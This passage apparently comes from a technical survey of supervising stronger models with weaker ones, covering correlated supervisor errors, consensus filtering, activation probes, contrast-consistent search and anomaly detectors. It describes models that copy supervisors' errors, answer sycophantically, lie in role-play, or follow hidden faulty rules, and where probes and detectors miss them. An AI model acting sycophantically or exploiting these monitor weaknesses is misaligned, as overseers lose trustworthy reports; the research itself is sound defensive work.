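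Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher among the more capable models. A stronger second supervisor may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the first.

The amount of shared error varies widely by task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

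Choosing the second supervisor from a different model family helps less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower in different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activations it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Developers may do better by choosing a panel's models for their measured diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that such panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks tested, though the difference was often only about one question in a hundred.

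People may be a more independent reference. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

Agreement between references is more informative when it contradicts a label. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

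### Training only on agreed labels

*Consensus filtering* keeps the labels that several references agree on and drops or downweights the rest. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of consensus to train a reward model that scores each step of an argument about how switching off one gene affects another. Experts could not practically label millions of these steps, so the supervisors were a Qwen3 judge with three different prompts and several smaller Qwen3 models, which tested whether they could reach the known final answer from each step.

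For each step, Chan and colleagues measured how much the supervisors agreed on it and on the 20 steps most similar to it. Training only on steps with high agreement on both measures used about 62% of the labels and gave nearly the same result as using them all, an F1 of about 64% on a type of cell absent from training. Adding steps on which the supervisors disagreed, but whose similar steps had high agreement, improved the result further, although training on those added steps alone worked poorly.

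This is good evidence that many of the labels were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the filter removes copied errors. The neighbour score measures agreement, not correctness. If the supervisors share a systematic error, they will probably agree on the similar steps too, and the error will pass both tests. The risk is greater here because all the supervisors come from one model family. Trust functions, which use the supervisor's activations, have done better than filtering by agreement.

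### When the student departs from its supervisor

Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairings of weak supervisor and strong student on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' study. The more alike the student and supervisor were before training, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected the difference in accuracy between them, and controlling for that difference weakened it to −0.35.

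The student trained on the supervisor's labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same student, trained on correct answers, got right. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct answers got wrong. It had therefore learned some correct answers from its supervisor as well as some mistakes, and a developer who simply pushed it away from the supervisor's answers could remove the correct ones along with the mistakes.

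After training, close agreement with the supervisor is a poor measure of quality. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 27-billion-parameter teacher into a 9-billion-parameter student on competition mathematics. When the student made an error, they had the teacher continue from the error and also restart from just before it, then used the success rates to decide whether to keep the faulty text in training. This student solved 57.8% of held-out tasks, compared with 51.7% for the best alternative, but agreed with its teacher the least at the end of training (57%, compared with 63% to 78% for the alternatives).

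The size of the disagreement did not show which errors were worth keeping. It predicted whether continuing or restarting would work better with an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. However, the study was small, the best student's training used about three times as many teacher tokens, and the success rates depended on knowing the correct answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore show that a better student can agree less with its teacher, but they do not establish that lower agreement causes the improvement.

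*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It constructs a case where the teacher is better than any student could be, yet a student trained to match it directly never becomes the best possible student, even with unlimited data. The paper's remedy is to correct the teacher first, using trusted scores on other questions.

A student can also be confidently wrong where its supervisor was unsure. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained students on a weaker model's choices between pairs of responses, using four training recipes and two datasets. They counted a blind-spot error when the student gave the better response a probability below 25% and the supervisor gave it between 25% and 75%. These errors made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the students' mistakes.

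Their share rose with the variance of the student's confidence scores (a rank correlation of 0.93). The covariance between the student's and supervisor's scores, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, was a weaker predictor (0.60, not statistically significant). Osooli and colleagues call the result exploratory because it rests on only eight combinations of recipe and dataset. Part of the link with variance may follow from the definitions, because a student whose scores all stay near 50% cannot be confidently wrong.

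The measure does not separate copied errors from new ones. If a supervisor assigns the better response a probability of 45%, it chooses the worse one, and the training label records that choice but not the probability. A student that becomes confident in the worse response has then copied an error. If the supervisor assigned the better response 55%, the label was correct and the error is the student's own. Developers can tell these cases apart if they save the supervisor's probabilities along with its labels.

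### Consulting the same supervisor twice

The easiest way to get a second reference is to sample more answers from the supervisor itself. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 samples on science and mathematics questions. The share of a model's samples that agreed with its most common answer only weakly predicted whether that answer was correct, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. This share was least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

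A teacher's likelihoods, the probabilities it gives to text, are another possible check. In on-policy distillation, they determine which of the student's solutions training reinforces. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, sampled 16 solutions per question from each student and compared the distillation loss on correct and incorrect ones. The incorrect solution had the lower loss on 22% to 39% of mathematics questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the incorrect solution had the lower loss 60% to 66% of the time with Qwen teachers, so choosing the solution with the lower loss was less accurate than choosing at random.

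Larger teachers were barely better, and on SuperGPQA the 32-billion-parameter teacher did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. Zhan and colleagues interpret the lower loss as a sign that the teacher assigns the wrong solution a higher probability. But the loss compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's and adds up the differences over the whole solution, so the student's confidence and the solution's length may account for some of the result.

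Asking the teacher to criticise a solution gives a different signal. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this on 85 incorrect student solutions to mathematics problems that the teacher could usually solve. The teacher answered correctly 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it had to continue from late in the student's solution. The share of its answers that matched the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher was copying the student, so close agreement between them would have been a warning sign.

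But when the same teacher had to list the errors in the student's text without seeing the correct answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real. This share was about the same whether or not the teacher could still finish the problem correctly. With one more prompt, a developer can therefore compare how a teacher continues a solution with the errors it finds when it criticises one.

The figures measure how many of the listed errors were real, not how many errors the teacher missed. A high score was also easier to reach because all the solutions were wrong and a later step that carried forward an earlier mistake counted as a real error. Before relying on critiques, a developer should also have the teacher criticise correct solutions from a probe set, to find out how often it objects to them.

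## What a model's activations reveal

A model's answer may leave out information that the model has. For example, a teacher model that continues a faulty solution can often list the solution's errors when asked. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect such information. If a student model repeats its supervisor's mistake while its activations contain the correct answer, lack of ability does not explain the mistake.

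### Training an activation probe

For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. The values at a given layer are that layer's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. A developer trains a probe on them in five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save the activations at each layer, usually at the last token, because that position can draw on all the text before it.
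2. Label the questions whose answers the developer trusts.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations of one layer.
4. Use trusted questions held back from step 3 to choose the layer.
5. Test the probe on harder questions, or questions of another kind, with independent answers.

The model itself does not change. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the most common classifier, logistic regression:

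P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one per activation. Training adjusts w, the *truth direction*, so that true statements score high and false ones low. A simpler method, *difference in means*, sets w to the average activations for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

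Some probes classify a statement in the input, such as "Paris is in France", as true or false, and others classify an answer the model has just given. The latter can flag the student's errors directly, but they may also pick up signs of hesitation or the answer's length, which have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

### What a hit and a miss mean

The questions whose answers a developer trusts are mostly ones the supervisor gets right. On these questions, the correct answer, the supervisor's answer and the student's output are usually the same, so a probe that fits them could have learned to predict any of the three. A developer can tell which of the three it learned only by testing it on questions the supervisor gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

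To test the student that reverses its answers to double negatives, a developer trains a probe on other questions and applies it to the 150 double negatives on which the student repeats the supervisor's error. If the probe gives the correct answer on 135 of them, the activations contain information that the output contradicts. If it gives the wrong answer on 135, it has probably learned to predict the student's output. If it is right on half of them, it has found nothing useful.

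Even the first result needs checking, because a probe can learn to compute the answer from activations that only record the question. For example, the first digit of a sum is easy to guess from the first digits of the two numbers. Fitting the same probe to simple features of the question shows how much of its accuracy comes from this. A developer also needs a control student that answers correctly before attributing the student's output to the supervisor's labels.

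A probe may fail to find the correct answer for several reasons. The student may never have been able to find the answer, or training may have erased it. The answer may be in another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. The probe may also have learned a shortcut that worked only on the trusted questions. Fitting a second probe with correct labels for the difficult questions narrows down the cause. If the second probe succeeds on new questions of that kind, the activations contained the information and the first probe failed to transfer.

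### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard testbed for these methods in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained these models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

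Bob's errors are systematic. When checking addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects 55. He judges a film or product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. To decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he checks whether it lies east of Greenwich.

In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of each set) and applied it to Bob's hard questions (the hardest quarter). They scored it with a version of PGR in which 0% is an AUROC of 0.53, the result when a probe learns Bob's answers, and 100% is 0.87, the result on Alice's hard questions with correct labels.

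Several of the methods used *contrast pairs*, in which the model reads each question twice, once with each possible answer after it, and the probe takes both sets of activations as input.

| Method | Gap recovered, trained on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
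| Difference in means | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression | 68% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component (no labels) | 54% | 36% |

The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 on questions that the model had learned to answer wrongly and that were harder than any in the method's training data. When only the name changed, it recovered 89% of the gap. Most of the remaining gap arose because the probe did not transfer fully between contexts, since a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's.

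Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers switched to tracking Bob's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose improvement over chance on the training distribution was within 5% of the best layer's. A developer would not have detected the problem with the later layers from the probe's score on trusted questions.

Results also depended on how the models were trained. The best method recovered 76% of the gap when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, and 69% when it changed every weight. In a test on one model, varying the wording of the questions lowered the average recovery across all methods from 63% to 41%.

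This result is encouraging but limited, because half of these models' training rewarded correct answers and the name in the prompt indicated when to give them. A student trained on a single fallible supervisor gets no such signal, and may be less likely to keep computing the truth where the supervisor is wrong. Anomaly detection methods have also scored highly on the same testbed.

### Wrong labels learned by heart

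In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) left out the helpful name. They trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a random wrong answer. The models could fit those wrong answers only by memorising them.

The models first learned to add. By step 4,000 they gave the correct sum on nearly all the mislabelled examples, although they had never seen those sums labelled correctly. After step 5,000 they began to give the memorised wrong answers instead. By the end they did so almost every time on these examples, while still adding new numbers correctly.

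Du and colleagues used the *logit lens* to test whether the trained models still computed the true sum. This method applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. It needs no training, so it cannot learn to compute the sum itself. On the mislabelled examples, the third of four layers favoured the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the final layer the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the models often computed the correct digit and then replaced it with the memorised one.

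Du and colleagues found something similar on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model must first identify the mentor. A linear probe read the correct final answer from the activations in more than 30% of mislabelled cases, compared with 5% by chance. Memorisation had built on the correct computation. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the activations, the model also became worse at recalling the memorised wrong answer, even though it could in principle have looked that answer up without the mentor.

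The change can be small. In the addition model, one neuron normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, but training had cut its activation from 2.07 to 0.18 for a single example, 3536 + 4028. The correct sum is 7564, and the model had memorised 6108. Restoring the earlier activations in the relevant layer sharply reduced memorisation and barely affected ordinary addition.

It is less clear that this extends to systematic errors. The model has to store a random wrong label as a separate exception, which does not affect new questions. But it can learn a supervisor's rule, such as reversing double negatives, as a separate computation that need not involve finding the correct answer. Bob's rules are closer to that case, and the model's activations still contained the correct answer, but the model was also trained on Alice's labels, which reinforced it.

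Heavier noise can also damage the representation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 20 to 40% of the labels when fine-tuning three pretrained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. At 40%, the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, and that of Llama-2-7B from 94.1% to 85.1%. Linear probes also recovered the correct sentiment less accurately than in models fine-tuned on clean labels. The activations changed most in the layers that held the most information about the task, even for some reviews that the model still classified correctly. If a probe can't recover the task information from a student trained on very noisy labels, the noise may have erased it.

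### Reading the supervisor's activations

A developer can also probe the supervisor to filter out its likely mistakes before training the student. *Trust Functions* does this with a small neural network that takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The developer trains this network on a benchmark with known answers, applies it to the supervisor's answers to new questions, and trains the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

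| Task | AUROC | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 0.92 | 98% |
| Mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 0.83 | 69% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

The general-knowledge figure averages results that vary widely across benchmarks. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, AUROC was 1.00 on OpenBookQA, surprisingly high for such a weak teacher, and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations.

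The study measures success by *recovery*, the student's improvement from training as a percentage of its improvement when trained on the same number of correct labels. (PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's score instead.) Across eight students on general knowledge, recovery was 93 to 114% with the trust function and 39 to 94% with a filter that kept labels on which two teachers agreed. The gap between the two methods was largest for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, which scored 73.8% untrained, 76.7% with the agreement filter, 80.9% with the trust function and 81.2% with correct labels.

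A simpler filter keeps the answers to which the teacher gives the highest probability. When the teacher was first given five worked examples, this filter achieved 86 to 99% recovery for the five Qwen3 students, compared with 93 to 104% for the trust function. The trust function's advantage was larger for OLMo2. Because the simpler filter came close for Qwen3, a developer should try it before training a network on the teacher's activations.

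Part of the benefit comes from which questions the trust function keeps. In chess, it favoured easier puzzles, and choosing random puzzles of the same difficulty recovered part of the gain for the smaller students but did not help the larger ones. On Omni-MATH, nearly a third of the labels it kept were wrong, yet the students did almost as well as with correct labels.

The trust function depends heavily on the format of the task. When trained on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on other multiple-choice benchmarks, but when trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.56, little better than guessing. It also needs a fair number of labelled examples. In chess, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

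A developer must also decide how many labels to keep. In the general-knowledge experiments, the study kept as many labels as the teacher had correct answers, up to 2,000. Counting those answers requires the answer key. The study also tried setting the threshold with a small labelled sample from the new task instead. This method met its target of at most 10% wrong labels but kept only 16.1% of the pool.

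Wrong labels pass the filter when their activations look like those of correct answers. These may include the errors the teacher makes most confidently, so even a training set that is 98% correct can contain a pattern of errors that the student can copy. The labels used to train the trust function must come from an independent source. If they come from the supervisor or share its mistakes, the trust function learns to approve those mistakes.

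### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to avoid trusted labels altogether. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The model reads "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts, so that the words themselves give less away, CCS looks for a direction w that turns each text into a probability of being true. It minimises

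[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes giving 0.5 to everything. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. The method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to give "Yes" a probability of 0.85. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate in their evaluation.

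Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

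Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of a question, not only truth, can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h be the property's value, 1 or 0, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. For the student in the double-negative example, "what the supervisor would answer" therefore gives the same loss as the truth.

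They tested which property CCS finds in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many CCS runs learned to distinguish the two words instead of positive and negative reviews. When the prompt contained a character's opinion of the review, CCS mostly predicted that opinion. In a subtler test, the prompt explained that a character always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting point, predicted her wrong answers about companies and the correct answers about everything else.

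Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a perfect score exists for any property, not that a linear probe can express that property or that training will find it. They also note that the probe may not have detected the character's opinion at all, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

Predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what many people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Adding further rules of logic would not exclude these sets of beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt a possible defence of CCS, that few properties of a text are as consistent as truth, so a developer could list them and pick the right one. The same problem applies to a student trained on human labels, because representing its annotators' beliefs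 would help it predict their labels.

The results from the quirky models give some support for CCS. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions, it rarely reproduced Bob's false answers, and its score on those questions predicted how well it would transfer more reliably than a supervised probe's score did. But the share of the gap it recovered fell from 54% to 15% when they trained it on all the questions, which CCS is meant to allow because it needs no labels. CCS therefore still needed a trusted subset of questions, and logistic regression did better when one was available.

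### Whether truth probes transfer

Supervised probes can also find an arbitrary property unless the labels rule it out. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements. On the negated ones, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A developer who used such a probe to check the student that reverses double negatives could easily mistake the probe's error for the student's.

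Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but the best layer depended on the task. Probes could detect truth in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic or for statements that require counting several cities. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred less well as statements needed more steps to check, and that asking the model to judge correctness changed the direction the probes learned. A probe trained on facts may therefore not reliably detect errors in reasoning.

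Probes can also fail by learning shortcuts that predict the labels. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, point out that a model's correct answers often differ from its wrong ones in length or phrasing. To stop a probe from using these differences, they append "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to predict whether the appended word fits. Correct and wrong answers each appear equally often with both words, so neither the answer's style nor the word alone predicts the label.

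They trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on two other datasets. On the model Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe scored 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. The probe with the balanced labels scored 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on PopQA. Across three models, probes with balanced labels beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on the other datasets. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even the improved probes scored only 0.57 to 0.74 on new datasets, too low for a developer to rely on them to judge a single answer.

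Other tests have gone much better. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a probe trained on simple true statements had to detect lies told by Llama 3.3 70B in role-play. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses. Differences in training data may explain much of the variation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes on personas that state falsehoods, and treats this mainly as a comparison of training sets. For instance, a probe trained on bare factual statements could perform poorly on text in chat format.

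*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to copied errors, a test of sycophancy. Llama 3.3 70B answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. The researchers collected the cases in which the model switched from its first answer to the expert's. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers.

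The activations still contained the information, since a probe trained on sycophantic answers detected new ones almost perfectly, and one trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some truth directions that hold across many subjects and others that hold in only one, and that a probe trained on a single subject finds a mixture of the two. When they shifted the activations along a subject-specific direction, the model became more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. A probe may therefore detect the truth from activations that the model does not use to choose its answer.

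Post-training may be part of the problem. In the pretrained versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. A developer therefore cannot assume that a probe that works before post-training will also work on the finished student, where the supervisor's errors would be.

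A developer can test a probe by training a student on labels with a known mistake, fitting the probe to trusted questions of the same format, and checking whether the probe gives the correct answer where the student repeats the mistake. If it doesn't, the developer can conclude little from the probe's failure to flag the supervisor's real errors.

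## Anomaly detection in training records and activations

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, whereas an activation probe needs labels for the property it should detect. The anomaly detector can therefore flag kinds of error that nobody anticipated. Developers can use one on the record of how a model learned each training example, or on the model's activations after training.

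### How a network learns each example

Suppose a photograph of a bird carries the label "dog". Training on that photograph pushes the network towards "dog", but training on other photographs of birds pushes it towards "bird". The network answers "bird" for most of training, and switches to "dog" only when it has memorised the exception. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use this delay to find wrong labels. In each epoch they record

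margin = score of the given label − highest score of any other label,

where the scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The *area under the margin* is the average margin over the epochs, and wrong labels tend to have a low or negative one.

Unusual examples with correct labels can also have low average margins. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative average, so zero would have been a poor cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues find a better one by moving a random subset of the training images into an invented extra category. With 45,000 images and ten real categories, this subset is one eleventh of the data, or about 4,100 images. The images have nothing in common, so the network can learn the invented label only by memorising them one at a time. The researchers count any other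 image as mislabelled if its average margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of the invented category. They stop training before the network has memorised much, and repeat the procedure with another subset to check the images they moved the first time.

The method works well on random errors. When Pleiss and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, a network trained on everything misclassified 43.3% of test images. Removing the flagged examples reduced this to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained on only the correct labels.

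*Confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed, uses predicted probabilities instead of a training history:

1. Train the network on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a network that never saw it.
2. For each label, average the probability that the network gives it on the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
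3. Flag an example if the probability of some other label reaches that other label's threshold.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train again.

Using a separate threshold for each label keeps the method from assigning too many examples to a label that the network predicts too confidently. In ImageNet, a large image collection, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

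Both methods come from image classification and are harder to apply when fine-tuning a language model. Fine-tuning often lasts one to three epochs, which leaves few margins to average, and a written answer has no single label whose score could represent the whole answer. Developers do use the underlying idea when they discard labels to which a model assigns low probability, but the attempts by EleutherAI and by Merdjanovska and colleagues had mixed results.

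### Why systematic errors escape

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. A leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every photograph of a leopard has the same chance of each wrong label. Egashira and colleagues define random errors in checkers similarly. A supervisor that reverses its answer on double negatives violates the assumption, because its errors depend on the wording of the question.

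The earlier example of 1,000 labels, with 150 reversed double negatives and 50 random slips, shows the effect. Suppose the network has learned both the task and the reversal, and is 95% confident in each prediction. It agrees with 950 labels, so the threshold, which is its average confidence in the given label, is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.905. On the 50 slips it gives the other answer a probability of 0.95, which is above the threshold, so confident learning flags them. On the 150 double negatives it gives the other answer a probability of only 0.05, so the method misses them. If the network has instead learned the task but not the reversal, and is 80% confident in each prediction, the threshold falls to 0.68 and the method flags all 200 errors.

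| What the network has learned | Slips flagged | Reversed double negatives flagged | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 | 0 of 800 |
| The task and the reversal | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 150 of 950 |

In the second case, the error rate falls only from 20% to 15.8% even though every flag is correct, so checking the flags by hand might falsely reassure a developer.

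Area under the margin has the same weakness. A single mislabelled bird conflicts with all the other birds, but a double negative with a reversed label is consistent with 149 others, and training on them raises its margin as if the label were correct. The invented category does not help, because its labels are deliberately random, so the cut-off reflects how a network memorises exceptions.

The outcome depends on when the network learns the pattern. It can learn simple patterns very early, as with the errors on the longest questions in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but it learns some patterns late. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly for some names and by a faulty rule for others. The models often learned the correct answers first and the faulty rule afterwards. On some tasks the validation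 loss rose substantially before the model had learned the rule at all. Scores from the early stage of such a run could expose systematic errors too, but it is hard to know when that stage ends, because the loss keeps falling as the model learns the errors.

The flags may also miss mistakes that matter to people. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's flags on CIFAR-10 with human judgements of the same images and found that the two sets of errors did not match.

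### Distance from trusted activations

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks at how a model arrives at an answer. The developer runs the model on trusted examples, fits a statistical distribution to the activations, and flags new examples whose activations are unlikely under that distribution. The developer hopes that a model following a faulty rule will have different activations from one working out the correct answer, even if nobody can identify the rule.

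The usual score is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of activations for the new example, μ is the average over the trusted examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Distance counts for more in directions where trusted examples vary little.

Take just two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Writing the two values as a and b, the formula becomes

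D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

| New example (a, b) | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The example at (1, −1) is half as far from the mean as (2, 2) in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because the two activations normally rise and fall together and here they have moved in opposite directions. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and only 0.7% have a larger one than (1, −1). A detector that flags the most distant 1% by this measure would flag (1, −1) but not (2, 2).

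A real model has far more than two activations. With 4,096 per token, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few thousand trusted examples. In their 2023 study, Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by training one activation probe per layer and fitting the distribution to the probes' outputs, which gives only a few dozen numbers per question.

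They fitted the distance on easy questions in which the name Alice was the cue to answer correctly, then tested whether it could separate hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's. The average AUROC was 0.94 with logistic regression probes and 0.90 with contrast-consistent search. Detection was close to perfect on most tasks but weaker on capital cities, book authors and science questions, where the models' answers differed little between the two names, so there was less to detect.

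### EleutherAI's 2025 test

These scores may have been inflated, because every normal example contained the name Alice and a detector could do well just by responding to its absence. Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, with four of the "correct" names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind, so the detector saw new, harder questions and unfamiliar names at once.

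They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested detectors in two settings. In the *online* setting, the detector has only the trusted examples, as it would if it had to catch an error the first time it occurred. In the *offline* setting, it also has the unlabeled test examples, as it might if a developer collected suspicious cases over time and kept improving the detector.

The best offline detector, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the test examples vary most and gives extra weight to distance along them. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

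| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.00 on each | 1.00 on each |
| Squaring | – | 1.00 |
| Is the city's population above 30,000? | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 |

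With Llama, the detector was only a little better than guessing on tasks other than arithmetic. This is partly because Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such model–task pairs, but their averages match the single-task results only if some of these pairs are included. Without these three tasks, Llama's average rises to 0.90.

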